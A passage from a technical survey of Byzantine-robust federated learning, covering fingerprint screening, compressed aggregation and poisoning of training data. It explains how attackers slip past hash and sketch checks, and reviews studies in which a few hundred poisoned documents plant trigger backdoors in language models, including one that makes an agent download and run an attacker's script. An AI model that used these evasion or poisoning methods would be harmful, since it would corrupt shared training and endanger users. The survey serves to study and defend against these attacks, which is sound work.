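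Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change any of its bits. For example, the dot product of (1, −2) with the column (3, 1) is 1, and with (3000, 1000) it is 1,000, so the bit is 1 in both cases. An update that is a thousand times too long therefore has the same hash as the original. The masks also prevent the aggregator from checking the length of any single contribution.

The hash doesn't even determine the direction of the whole update, because an attacker can multiply each column by a different number. Suppose an update has 1,000 columns of equal length and the attacker scales up one of them enormously. The new update is then almost at right angles to the original (the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.03), but all their hash bits agree.

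Cheng and colleagues report a correlation of more than 0.98 between the number of differing bits and the ordinary distance between gradients. That can hold only for gradients of similar length, because doubling an update moves it far from the original without changing any bits.

### Trusted aggregators and last round's update

Contributors in LSHFed can't misreport their own hashes, because the aggregators compute them. But Cheng and colleagues must assume that the aggregators are honest. A dishonest one could calculate the bits of the previous round's update and send those. The distance would be zero, so the verifier would choose that group.

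An attacker can also manipulate the standard if it comes from the previous round. In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) studied a system that accepts updates if they are not too long and point in roughly the same direction as a reference. When the reference was the previous average, an adaptive attacker gradually steered it until the system accepted false updates and rejected honest ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's score for recognising 15 kinds of network traffic fell to 0.012, compared with about 0.7 without an attack.

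Aljumaily and colleagues avoided this by computing the reference from a small clean dataset. With this reference and a limit on the length of each update, the score was 0.641 when 30% of the contributors were adaptive attackers. The model had only 2,319 parameters, and the attack was not aimed at hashes. However, LSHFed depends on the previous round in the same way, because its verifier uses trusted training only to set the standard for the first round.

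### Half the contributors malicious

In LSHFed's main result, accuracy hardly fell when half of the contributors were malicious. On MNIST it was 97%, compared with 98% without an attack. On CIFAR-10 it was 99% with and without an attack, while Krum's accuracy fell to between 48% and 58%. Cheng and colleagues report no detection rates, so it is unclear how often LSHFed excluded attackers.

Their security analysis assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious. If exactly half are malicious, the updates alone can't show which group is honest. The trusted first round could supply that information, but its influence fades as later rounds replace the standard.

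The grouping makes the result harder to explain. Most tests had ten contributors, five of whom trained in each round for two aggregators. If half of the ten are malicious and the system draws the five at random, splitting them into groups of two and three, both groups contain an attacker in about 70% of rounds, so the verifier has to choose a group with an attacker in it. LSHFed also gives contributors reputation scores, which make suspected attackers less likely to train in later rounds. These scores may account for much of the success, but the experiments don't test the hash without them.

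The reported accuracies need checking. Residual networks of this kind usually reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch, not 99%. With a plain average and false labels, the reported accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% as the share of attackers rose from 10% to 50%. These figures exactly match the share of honest contributors, which seldom happens on an ordinary test set. They may come from the contributors' own data, including the attackers' false labels.

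The attackers either trained on false labels or replaced their gradients with random noise. This hash detects noise easily because about half of the noise's hash bits are wrong. None of the attackers changed the length of an honest update, a change the hash can't detect.

### Invariances that a new seed cannot remove

The table compares the three main systems. The model sizes are the largest that each paper tested.

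| | TinyGuard | LiBRA | LSHFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that leave the fingerprint the same | Reordering entries within a layer | Rescaling neurons without changing outputs | Multiplying any column by a positive number |
| Who computes the fingerprint | Server | Each contributor | Aggregators, assumed honest |
| Secret from attackers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Contributors | 50 to 150 | 100, with 10 or 12 per round | 10 to 100 |
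| Parameters | 22 million, about 220,000 of them trained | 4.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Tested attacks designed for the fingerprint | One optimisation method | None | None |

Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were limited in scale, that they have no formal guarantees against adaptive attackers and that they did not test backdoor attacks. Tijani and colleagues designed LiBRA to compare models with different architectures, but they tested it only with contributors whose models had the same architecture and whose data came from the same distribution. Cheng and colleagues list no limitations, but they tested unevenly distributed data and found no loss of accuracy.

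Drawing the random seed late protects a linear sketch, but it would not stop the attacks in the first row of the table. TinyGuard uses no randomness, so it has no seed to draw. Multiplying a column by a positive number leaves LSHFed's bits unchanged for every choice of planes, and rescaling a neuron leaves LiBRA's table unchanged for every set of patterns.

Additional checks can close some of these gaps. A limit on the length of each contribution would stop an LSHFed attacker from sending an update a thousand times too long, but not from enlarging some columns and shrinking others. A random projection drawn late would expose both this column rescaling and the reordering attack on TinyGuard, since each moves the update far from the original. If the server compared the projected parameters as well as the outputs, it would also detect that a LiBRA attacker had rescaled neurons. However, contributors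 with different architectures have no common set of parameters to project.

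## Averaging the compressed updates themselves

TinyGuard, LiBRA and LSHFed all use fingerprints for screening. The alternative is to average the fingerprints. Each contributor sends only a linear sketch of k numbers, and the server combines the sketches and expands the result into a step of d numbers. Changes in the null space of the sketch never reach the model, but the server must compensate for the information from honest updates that the sketch leaves out.

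### The cost of expanding a sketch

Suppose an update is (3, 4), and its sketch is the sum of its entries with random signs. If both signs are plus, the sketch is 7. The server expands the sketch by multiplying it by each entry's sign, which gives (7, 7). If the second sign is minus, the sketch is −1 and the expansion is (−1, 1). The average of the two expansions is (3, 4), so the method is right on average. But the squared lengths of the expansions are 98 and 2, which average to 50, twice the squared length of the original update.

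Shestakov and colleagues prove that a random-sign projection followed by this expansion multiplies the expected squared length by (d + k − 1)/k, which is about d/k for short sketches. With a billion parameters and a sketch of 10,000 numbers, the factor is about 100,000. The expanded update is then about 316 times as long as the original and almost at right angles to it.

The server therefore has to take smaller steps. In the example, halving the expansions gives (3.5, 3.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These are the parts of the update along two perpendicular directions, and they add up to (3, 4). In general, an expansion multiplied by k/d is roughly the part of the update along k random directions. The model needs about d/k rounds, with a new sketch in each, to make the progress of one uncompressed step. If the sketch never changed, the model could only move along the same k directions.

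### Scoring sketches against a trusted gradient

Shestakov and colleagues use this approach in Grad-BANT, a method for a server that has some trusted data of its own. In each round:

1. The server sends out the current parameters and the seed of a new random projection.
2. Each honest contributor projects its gradient to k numbers and sends them.
3. The server computes a gradient from the trusted data and projects it in the same way.
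4. It gives each contributor a score, which is the inner product of the contributor's sketch and the trusted sketch, minus (Lγ/2) times the squared length of the contributor's expanded sketch.
5. It ignores contributors whose score is zero or negative. It weights the others in proportion to their scores, smoothed over earlier rounds.
6. It averages the sketches with these weights, expands the result and takes a step of size γ.

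The trusted loss is the model's error on the trusted data, and the constant L limits how quickly the gradient of this loss can change.

Unlike a server that screens full updates by their sketches, Grad-BANT can let attackers see the current sketch and all the honest messages before they choose their own k numbers. The inner product in step 4 exactly equals that of the full trusted gradient and the contributor's expanded sketch, which is what would enter the model. By a standard inequality for smooth functions, a step of size γ along the expanded sketch lowers the trusted loss by at least γ times the score. Any contribution with a positive score therefore lowers the trusted loss, even if an attacker sent it, and so does a weighted average of such contributions. Attackers can still do harm that the trusted data don't reveal, for example by planting a backdoor.

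The score also shows why compression limits the step size. Suppose an honest gradient has length 1 and equals the trusted gradient. The inner product of their sketches is about 1 and the squared length of the expansion is about d/k, so the score is positive only if the step size γ is below about 2k/(dL). If d/k is 100,000, the server rejects this gradient when γ exceeds about 1/(50,000L), even though it matches the trusted gradient exactly.

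### Slower training and two remaining errors

Shestakov and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

4Δ / (γhwqT) + 2E² / q + 2Lγρ(1 + β)G² / q.

Δ is how far the trusted loss can fall from its starting value, h is the honest fraction, and w is the weight given to the newest scores. E² bounds the squared error of the trusted gradient, except for a part that shrinks with the honest gradient. G measures heterogeneity, as in Allouah and colleagues' bounds, and β is the distortion of the sketch. The number q is close to 1 if the trusted gradient is accurate and the distortion is small. The factor ρ comes from the expansion and is proportional to d/k for short sketches.

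The first term fades as training continues. The honest fraction appears only in this term, so an attacking majority slows training but doesn't stop it. The largest step that the theorem permits is inversely proportional to ρ, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to d/k. Each contributor sends k numbers per round, so it sends about as many in total as it would without compression, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a saving.

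The second term comes from the trusted data, and neither more rounds nor smaller steps reduce it. Grad-BANT relies on the whole trusted gradient, so its error stays large when there are few trusted examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues avoid this error by using clean data in only a few directions.

The third term comes from heterogeneity. At the largest permitted step, it equals G²/(1 + B²), where B measures the disagreement that grows with the gradient. Smaller steps reduce it but lengthen training. Since d/k cancels out, stronger compression slows training but does not increase this remaining error.

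### Tests with an attacking majority

The main tests used ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds by ten contributors who held similar data. Grad-BANT compressed each gradient to half its length. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached, in percent. TS-minimum-grad is one of the strongest uncompressed defences in the comparison. The ALIE attack sends the honest mean with a small shift in every parameter, and IPM sends a negative multiple of the honest mean.

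| Attack | Attackers | Plain average | TS-minimum-grad | Grad-BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.7 | 92.2 | 91.0 |
| False labels | 60% | 27.6 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Reversed gradients | 60% | 33.1 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Random noise | 40% | 13.2 | 90.1 | 62.0 |
| ALIE | 60% | 14.5 | 88.2 | 53.9 |
| IPM | 70% | 10.0 | 67.7 | 82.7 |

Grad-BANT did well against three of the attacks but lost far more accuracy than TS-minimum-grad under random noise and ALIE. The tests at other compression levels did not include these two attacks, so it is unclear whether compression caused the losses. None of the attackers used their knowledge of the sketch. When contributors held very uneven data, accuracy under false labels fell from 86.2% to 74.2%.

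Compression reduced traffic much more in these tests than in the theorem. When 60% of contributors used false labels, training took 71 rounds to reach 80% accuracy whether the sketches were nine tenths or one tenth as long as the gradient, so the shorter sketches needed only a ninth of the traffic of the longer ones. Randomly sampling a tenth of the coordinates gave only 54.6% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for a Gaussian projection, because sampling distorts the inner products that the scores depend on.

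Accuracy depended heavily on the trusted data. With 1,500 trusted images from all ten classes, the best accuracy in 100 rounds was 84.0% according to the paper's table, though its text gives 91.3%. Training on those images alone reached 60.9%, so the contributors improved accuracy a lot even though most of them were attackers. When the trusted images covered only two classes, accuracy never exceeded 16%.

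Shestakov and colleagues conclude that the number of trusted images has little effect, since accuracy peaked at about 84% with anything from 100 to 2,000 images. But with 1,000 or fewer, accuracy had dropped to between 62% and 68% by the last round. A server could keep the best model only if it had enough other clean data to identify it.

### How compression helps attackers hide

A server without trusted data has to compare contributors with one another, and careless compression makes this harder. Suppose all honest contributors have the same gradient g. Each sends a random tenth of its coordinates, and the server multiplies them by ten so that the result equals g on average. If each contributor chooses its own coordinates, the reconstructed updates differ widely, and their average squared distance from g is nine times the squared length of g.

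Allouah and colleagues' lower bound implies that when ten of 100 contributors are attackers, no robust rule can guarantee a squared error below an eighth of that average, or about 1.1 times the squared length of g. A server that discarded every message and returned zero would have a smaller error.

Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, reduce this noise by compressing changes in the gradients. In their method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, the server keeps an estimate of each contributor's gradient, and the contributor sends a compressed correction to it. As training converges, the gradients change less from round to round, so the corrections and their compression noise shrink, leaving attackers less room to "hide in the noise".

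Rammal and colleagues prove that, with their method, the error remaining after long training doesn't depend on the amount of compression. For an earlier method, Byz-VR-MARINA, the proven limit on this error grew by a factor of at least d/k when contributors sent random coordinates. The new method also converged faster in tests with 16 contributors, three of them attackers, although the task was only a small logistic regression.

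### One set of coordinates for everyone

A simpler remedy is for all contributors to send the same coordinates. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RoSDHB, in which the server draws a new random set of k coordinates each round. Honest contributors with identical gradients then send identical numbers, so compression no longer creates differences between them. Attackers know which coordinates the server has chosen, but they gain nothing from changing the others, because the server never receives them.

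All the reconstructed gradients still share a large error, since the server receives only k coordinates at a time. To smooth out this error, the server keeps a running average of each contributor's reconstructed gradients, called a momentum vector. It then applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the full-length momentum vectors.

RoSDHB therefore reduces communication but not the server's work. With 100 contributors and a billion parameters, the momentum vectors alone take up 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The server must also recognise each contributor from one round to the next, which is difficult if contributors come and go.

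Gupta and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the expected squared length of the honest gradient is at most of order

(d/k) / (T(1 − κB²)) + κG² / (1 − κB²),

where κ is the factor in the robust rule's guarantee, at best f/(n − 2f) for f attackers among n contributors. The second term is of the same order as the best possible error without compression. As in Grad-BANT, compression costs rounds but doesn't raise the final error. G² is still a sum over all the parameters, so the result doesn't remove the factor of √d that affects rules based on total variance.

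The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. The theorem requires a step size of at most k/(23,200dL). At the largest permitted step size, the first term takes about 522,000 × d/k rounds to fall below the bound that smoothness alone gives for the starting point. If contributors send a tenth of their coordinates, that is more than five million rounds, while the experiments ran for 250 or 300.

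### RoSDHB and Byz-DASHA-PAGE compared

For the part of the error that fades, Gupta and colleagues replace the factor d/k with

1 + 4(d/k − 1)(1/√n + √κ)

in the most favourable bound for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. Suppose 100 contributors each send a tenth of their coordinates. With one attacker among them, this factor is about 8, compared with 10 for RoSDHB. With ten attackers it is about 17. Leaving out constants, the theory therefore favours Byz-DASHA-PAGE when attackers are rare and RoSDHB when they are common.

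Byz-DASHA-PAGE also needs an extra assumption, which limits how differently the honest contributors' gradients respond to a change in the parameters. Each contributor must store four full-length vectors instead of two and send the positions of its coordinates along with their values.

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, ten honest contributors trained alongside one or three attackers who used IPM. On MNIST, with a tenth or less of the coordinates sent, RoSDHB reached more than 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached over 70% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. When the MNIST data was split very unevenly among the honest contributors, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%.

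Shestakov and colleagues found a less consistent difference when 40% of contributors were attackers and each sent half of its coordinates. RoSDHB did better than Byz-DASHA-PAGE under false labels (59.5% against 56.5%) but worse under random noise (30.8% against 45.5%). RoSDHB's own tests on ResNet-18 compressed gradients by a factor of four at most, so they provide little evidence about sketches thousands of times shorter than the update.

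### Robust-compatible compression

In *FED-DPROC*, Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025) propose a general test for compression methods. A method is "robust-compatible" if compressing the updates, aggregating them and expanding the result still meets the robustness criterion that the aggregator meets without compression. In their system, contributors add random noise to their gradients for privacy and compress their momentum vectors with Count Sketch. The server then applies a rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean to the sketches.

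Their criterion limits the squared error to κ times the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean. If all the honest updates are equal, this distance is zero, so the server must return their common value exactly. The server can't guarantee this from sketches shorter than the updates, because different updates can have the same sketch.

Xia and colleagues account for the loss by adding one to three times d/k, multiplied by the squared length of the honest mean, to the permitted squared error. This term alone is larger than the squared error of a server that returns zero. They express the result as a larger κ, which grows without limit as the honest updates become more alike. They acknowledge that their bound gets looser in this case, but a κ that depends on the updates doesn't satisfy the original definition.

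The rest of their bound is too small, because the proof assumes that the sketching matrix hardly lengthens any vector. In their version of Count Sketch, each of the d columns has squared length 1, so the squared lengths sum to d. This sum is spread over at most k directions, so the matrix must multiply the squared length of some vector by at least d/k. The bound that Shestakov and colleagues use for random projections includes this factor.

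The experimental results were much better than the bound suggests. Three of the 15 contributors were attackers, and the models trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 rounds. With Krum, raising the compression from a factor of 10 to 50 lowered accuracy by about two to four points under most attacks, such as from 61.2% to 57.3% under false labels. These results support compression by a factor of 50 on a small network, but the proof doesn't explain them.

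### When each contributor sends only a few bits

All these theorems give upper limits on the error of particular methods. Whether short messages necessarily make attackers more powerful is a separate question, which theorists have answered for some simpler problems.

Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, study contributors who each hold one item from a list of A possible items. Each sends a single message of b bits, and the server estimates how common every item is. The attackers see the honest messages and replace a share ε of all messages. If contributors can send their whole item, the attackers can cause an error of order ε, measured as the share of the distribution that is wrong. With b bits, where 2ᵇ is less than A, the unavoidable error grows to about

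ε × √(A / 2ᵇ),

up to logarithmic factors. With 1,024 items and messages of four bits, attackers are therefore about eight times as powerful. If they control 1% of the contributors, the error rises from about 1% to about 8%.

The protocol that achieves this bound shows where the factor comes from. For each contributor, the protocol uses public randomness to sort the 1,024 items into 16 groups of about 64, and the contributor sends the number of the group that contains its item. A false message therefore changes about 64 estimates instead of one. Because the groups are random, many of these changes work against the attacker's aim, so the net effect is about √64, or eight.

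Acharya and colleagues also study a server that only has to decide whether the items follow a known distribution. Short messages help attackers there too, although the upper and lower bounds don't always match.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) studies messages that are restricted in what they reveal instead of in length. In local differential privacy, contributors randomise their own messages so that nobody can infer much about their data. Suppose each contributor holds +1 or −1, and sends the true value 55% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. The average message is then a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies it by ten. This also multiplies the effect of every false message. If attackers change 1% of the messages from −1 to +1, the estimate rises by 0.2, whereas without randomisation it would rise by 0.02.

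How much attackers gain depends on what the server estimates. Let p be the privacy level, with smaller values giving more privacy. Cheu and colleagues show that when the server estimates the frequencies of A items, attackers can do about √A/p times as much damage as they could by lying about their data without this randomisation. For averages of vectors with length at most 1, such as shortened gradients, the factor is only about 1/p when error is measured by ordinary distance. The error the attackers cause then doesn't grow with √d, although the sampling error does. But if the permitted length grows with √d, the damage does too.

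Neither paper covers a sketch of k real numbers, and both study protocols in which each contributor sends only one message. RoSDHB's contributors send a new set of coordinates in every round, so the server eventually receives every coordinate many times. This is why its final error can be of the same order as without compression, even though Acharya and colleagues prove that short messages make attackers stronger in their problem. RoSDHB's proof guarantees that error only after millions of rounds, and none of these bounds shows how much compression helps attackers in a shorter run.

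## From an error in the average to harm in a large model

The bounds in the previous sections limit how far one robust average can lie from the honest one. A training run computes thousands of averages, and users deal only with the finished model. Whether a small error in each round is safe depends on how the errors combine and which behaviour they change.

### Small errors that add up

In the earlier example with a billion parameters and 100 contributors, the average has a random error of about 3,162 in each round, and ten attackers can hide a shift of about 1,054 from a spectral filter. Random errors partly cancel, so over T rounds they add up to only about 3,162√T. If the attackers always push in the same direction, their shifts add up to about 1,054T. The two totals are equal after nine rounds, and after 900 rounds the attackers' total is ten times as large. In the attackers' chosen direction,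 their shift is much larger than the random error from the first round, because the random error in any single direction is only about 0.1.

Honest gradients counteract this drift where the loss is curved. If the attackers shift the average gradient by s in a direction with curvature μ, the parameters settle about s/μ from the minimum, where the honest gradient balances the attack. The same shift moves the parameters a hundred times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, and large networks have many directions in which the loss is almost flat.

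*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) calls such attacks "time-coupled" and warns that robust aggregators alone are vulnerable to them. A server that evaluates each round without using earlier ones is at a disadvantage. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) reports that a rule that ignores the order of the gradients, and so does not track who sent each one, cannot provably converge to any chosen accuracy.

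Momentum supplies some of the missing history. Suppose each contributor sends nine tenths of its previous running average plus one tenth of its new gradient. If the noise is independent from step to step, its standard deviation in the running average is 23% of that in a single gradient, while a constant bias keeps its full size. An attacker who must keep its bias within the noise can therefore add less than a quarter as much, although the error due to heterogeneity remains.

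Information from earlier rounds also helps when only some contributors take part in each round. If a server draws ten contributors from 100, and 30 of the 100 are attackers, the attackers have a majority in about one round in 26. In the experiments in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, two methods without protection collapsed when such a round eventually occurred. The paper's own method uses information from earlier rounds to ensure that honest contributors outnumber attackers every time the server aggregates.

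Storing this history as fingerprints, or sketches, of 10,000 numbers each would take 4 megabytes for 100 contributors, compared with 400 gigabytes for full momentum vectors. But a server can average linear sketches over several rounds only if it keeps using the same matrix, which attackers can then learn. If the matrix changes every round, the sketches of a constant bias point in unrelated directions and cancel out like noise. The server can avoid this conflict by asking contributors for momentum vectors and sketching those, since each already contains the contributor's recent past. It can also keep a running suspicion score for each contributor.

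*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind. It immediately removes a contributor who exceeds a threshold by a factor of 100. Each smaller violation adds one to a counter, 100 clean steps in a row subtract one, and a count of five leads to a ban. Lowering the count protects honest contributors who occasionally exceed the threshold, but it also lets an attacker exceed it slightly once every 101 steps for the whole run.

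### Small changes with large effects

Distance from the honest average is also an imperfect measure of harm. If a text classifier adds up a weight for each word, an attacker who raises the weight of a made-up word from 0 to 10 changes the score only for texts that contain that word. In a billion-parameter update with noise of 0.001 per parameter, this raises the distance from the mean from about 32 to 33. Conversely, an attacker can rescale neurons and move the parameters very far without changing any output.

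Biswas and colleagues measured how a backdoor spreads when 16 participants fine-tune Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by averaging adapters with their neighbours. One attacker taught its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. For twelve rounds, the worst-affected honest participant refused about 5% of triggered requests, roughly the same as without an attacker, so a participant who tested only its own model would have found almost nothing. The rate then rose sharply, to 78% by the last round.

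Their defence, CHORUS, uses prompts to run two tests on each received adapter. In the first test, the prompt contains an example in which an odd word leads to a refusal. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal more readily than clean ones, and everyone who received the adapter votes on the result. The second test looks for refusal sentences that the adapter has memorised. If an adapter has already memorised a sentence, showing it in the prompt makes the adapter only slightly more likely to produce it. In the main setting, the tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters when used separately, and none when used together.

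Across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets, CHORUS caught every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones. For comparison, Biswas and colleagues ran AlignIns, which looks for unusual signs and directions in the parameters. It rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the backdoored ones. AlignIns was at a disadvantage because its designers meant it for a server that can compare all contributors. The result is still the clearest evidence so far that testing a model's behaviour can reveal a backdoor that inspecting its parameters misses. However, CHORUS checks only for refusals, so detecting a backdoor with another purpose would require other prompts.

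### Honest calculations on poisoned data

An attacker can also follow the protocol exactly and falsify only the data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that under certain conditions this can do as much harm as sending false gradients. In the paper's setting, each user has a personal model, and a penalty ties the personal models to a shared one. The loss must be convex, and a user must be able to bring their personal model as close as they like to the model their data describe by supplying enough consistent data. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions.

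If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge to a constant, they can get the same result by choosing a fixed false personal model and computing its gradients honestly. They can make the system learn that false model by using it to label a large dataset, which brings the shared model as close to the target as they like.

The equivalence applies to the end of training, not to a single round, and it doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. But an attacker who poisons the data has the advantage of being able to hand over the whole dataset and prove that every calculation was correct. A fingerprint may still show that the attacker's updates differ from the others', but the same is true for an honest contributor with unusual views.

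Servers might therefore wonder whether it is excessive to defend against arbitrary updates when false data are the more realistic threat. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, show that for a class of well-behaved losses it is not. If f of n contributors have entirely false data, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than order

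(f/n) × G²/μ,

where G² limits the heterogeneity and μ describes the curvature. Training with momentum and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean reaches an error of this order even against Byzantine contributors, so preparing for the stronger attacker costs little extra accuracy. Poisoned data also slow training down. With ten corrupted contributors among 100, the number of rounds needed to average out the noise is about 11 times as large as with none.

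The false examples may instead be spread across every contributor's data. If b of each contributor's m examples are false, the unavoidable error grows by about (b/m) × S/μ, where S is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. The paper concludes that, for the same overall share of false data, concentrating it in a few contributors does more harm than spreading it out when contributors hold different data. By the paper's formulas, this is true only if G² is larger than S, and spreading it out is worse if contributors hold similar data.

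Comparing contributors' updates, with or without fingerprints, also cannot detect scattered poison, because the poison shifts all the updates in the same way. Each contributor has to apply a robust rule to its own examples.

### Model size and the share of poison

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies how the size of a model affects the amount of poison it tolerates. In this setting every training example counts as a contributor. The server computes one gradient per example and combines them with the geometric median or the clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging. The models are linear and logistic regression with d parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones. The honest inputs must be equally likely to point in any direction. Hoang proves that the attackers can almost always turn any parameters they like into a resting point of the training if

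d ≥ 169 × H² / P².

The proof uses the fact that a random input with many entries is nearly at right angles to the direction in which the model should move. In both kinds of regression, an example's gradient is parallel to its input, so each honest gradient contributes little in that direction. If the server scales all the honest gradients to length 1, their sum has length at most about 13H/√d. P poisoned examples, each with as much influence as an honest one, can therefore hold the geometric median in place if P is at least 13H/√d. Squaring this condition gives the theorem.

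For linear regression, the attackers draw ordinary inputs and label them with the predictions of their target model. Once training reaches the target, the model fits the poisoned examples perfectly, so their gradients are zero, which holds the median at zero. The theorem proves that training will stay at the target if it gets there, but not that it will get there.

If there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, 1.7 million parameters are enough. The required ratio of poisoned to honest examples falls as 13/√d, where d is the number of parameters, to about 0.04% for a billion parameters and 0.0013% for a trillion. But the theorem also assumes at least 6,272 × d × ln d honest examples. For 1.7 million parameters, this is about 150 billion honest examples, along with 1.5 billion poisoned ones. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, which requires at least 728 × √(H ln d) poisoned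 examples, where H is the number of honest ones. With a billion parameters and a billion honest examples, the attackers would need about 100 million poisoned examples.

The result depends heavily on the aggregation rule. In linear regression, the same poisoned examples would move a model trained with a plain average only about 1% of the way to the target, although a single example of another kind could move it anywhere. A spectral filter with enough data would also resist these examples. With Gaussian inputs, when the model is a distance r from the correct one, the average honest gradient has length r, and the standard deviation in the most variable direction is about 1.4r. At 1% corruption the filter's error is about 0.14r, ignoring constants, which is too small to cancel the honest gradient. The theorem shows that a known weakness of the geometric median, the factor of √d, carries over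 to the trained model. Hoang leaves open whether the theorem extends to other rules.

The experiments tested the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean against attackers who sent very large gradients pointing away from the correct model. With 5,000 honest examples, adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, and the best model size shrank as the number of poisoned examples grew. In linear regression, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously harmed the trimmed mean. Simple classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing showed the same pattern with at most 1% poison. The largest regression models had as many parameters as honest examples, so these tests don't separate the effect of model size from that of a shortage of data.

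Hoang gives only an informal argument for neural networks, multiplying the threshold by the number of classes. Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher, because a neural network's gradients are not spread equally across all directions. If they vary substantially in only a few directions, the effective rank probably matters more than d.

The geometric median would have the same weakness if it were computed from distance-preserving sketches. A fingerprint that includes gradient length could show that the poisoned gradients shrink to nothing near the target, but the gradients of honest examples that the model has already learned also shrink to nothing.

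### A fixed number of documents

Developers usually pre-train language models with a plain average and no robust rule. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, measured how much poisoned data it takes to harm such a model. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models received more data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text.

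One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share needed therefore fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size, faster than the 1/√d in Hoang's theorem. However, the two results measure different things, because Hoang's attackers control the whole model and these attackers control only its response to one phrase. Clean data probably dilute the poison so little because they don't contain the trigger, so their gradients barely counteract the effect of the poisoned documents.

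Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In other tests, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, spreading the poisoned examples thinly across batches doesn't weaken the attack, and it also makes them hardest to notice. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

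Teaching a model more complicated behaviour takes more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models that operate a computer through typed commands. The poisoned documents stated, in ordinary prose, that certain file paths call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. Poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, and the later training stages used only clean data. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests for which the model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

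| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary file path | Trigger: a rare string of symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

All three models saw the same amount of data, so these results show that larger models learned the backdoor better from the same poison. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of requests containing the rare string. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

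Poisoning sometimes has a less lasting effect on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison that makes a model prefer one name or product over another, without any trigger. The effect on the base model was about the same at every size. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Instruction tuning may correct a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger, because ordinary instructions never contain the trigger.

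Untargeted poison affects ordinary measurements. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random share ε of the training data and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise followed a non-integer power of ε, whereas smooth models predict ε². They explain this with a model in which honest data have rare, very large values. The training procedure cuts off extreme values, and a higher cutoff keeps more honest information but admits more poison. For one typical tail heaviness, the damage grows as ε^1.33 when data are plentiful and as ε^0.6 when the number of examples is only proportional to the number of parameters. At 1% poison, these are 0.002 and 0.06, ignoring constants. Clean perplexity can therefore be a sensitive test for random corruption, but Hu and colleagues' results show that general tests reveal little about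 a backdoor.

### How open training runs check contributions

In each round of the Covenant-72B run, a mean of 24.4 participants submitted updates, and 16.9 had theirs included in the average. Each participant trained for 30 steps on its assigned data, then sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in its update, at 14 bits each. The compressed update was 146 times smaller than one with every entry at 32 bits, but it still took about 2 gigabytes. A fingerprint of 4,096 numbers would take 16 kilobytes.

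Lidin and colleagues describe a validator, Gauntlet, that decides whose updates count. It applies an update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small batch of text. To save time, it tests only some participants in each round, and it keeps a running ranking of all of them. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with that on other data. An update that helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because its sender has probably copied someone else's work. Gauntlet scales updates relative to their median length so that no single update can dominate.

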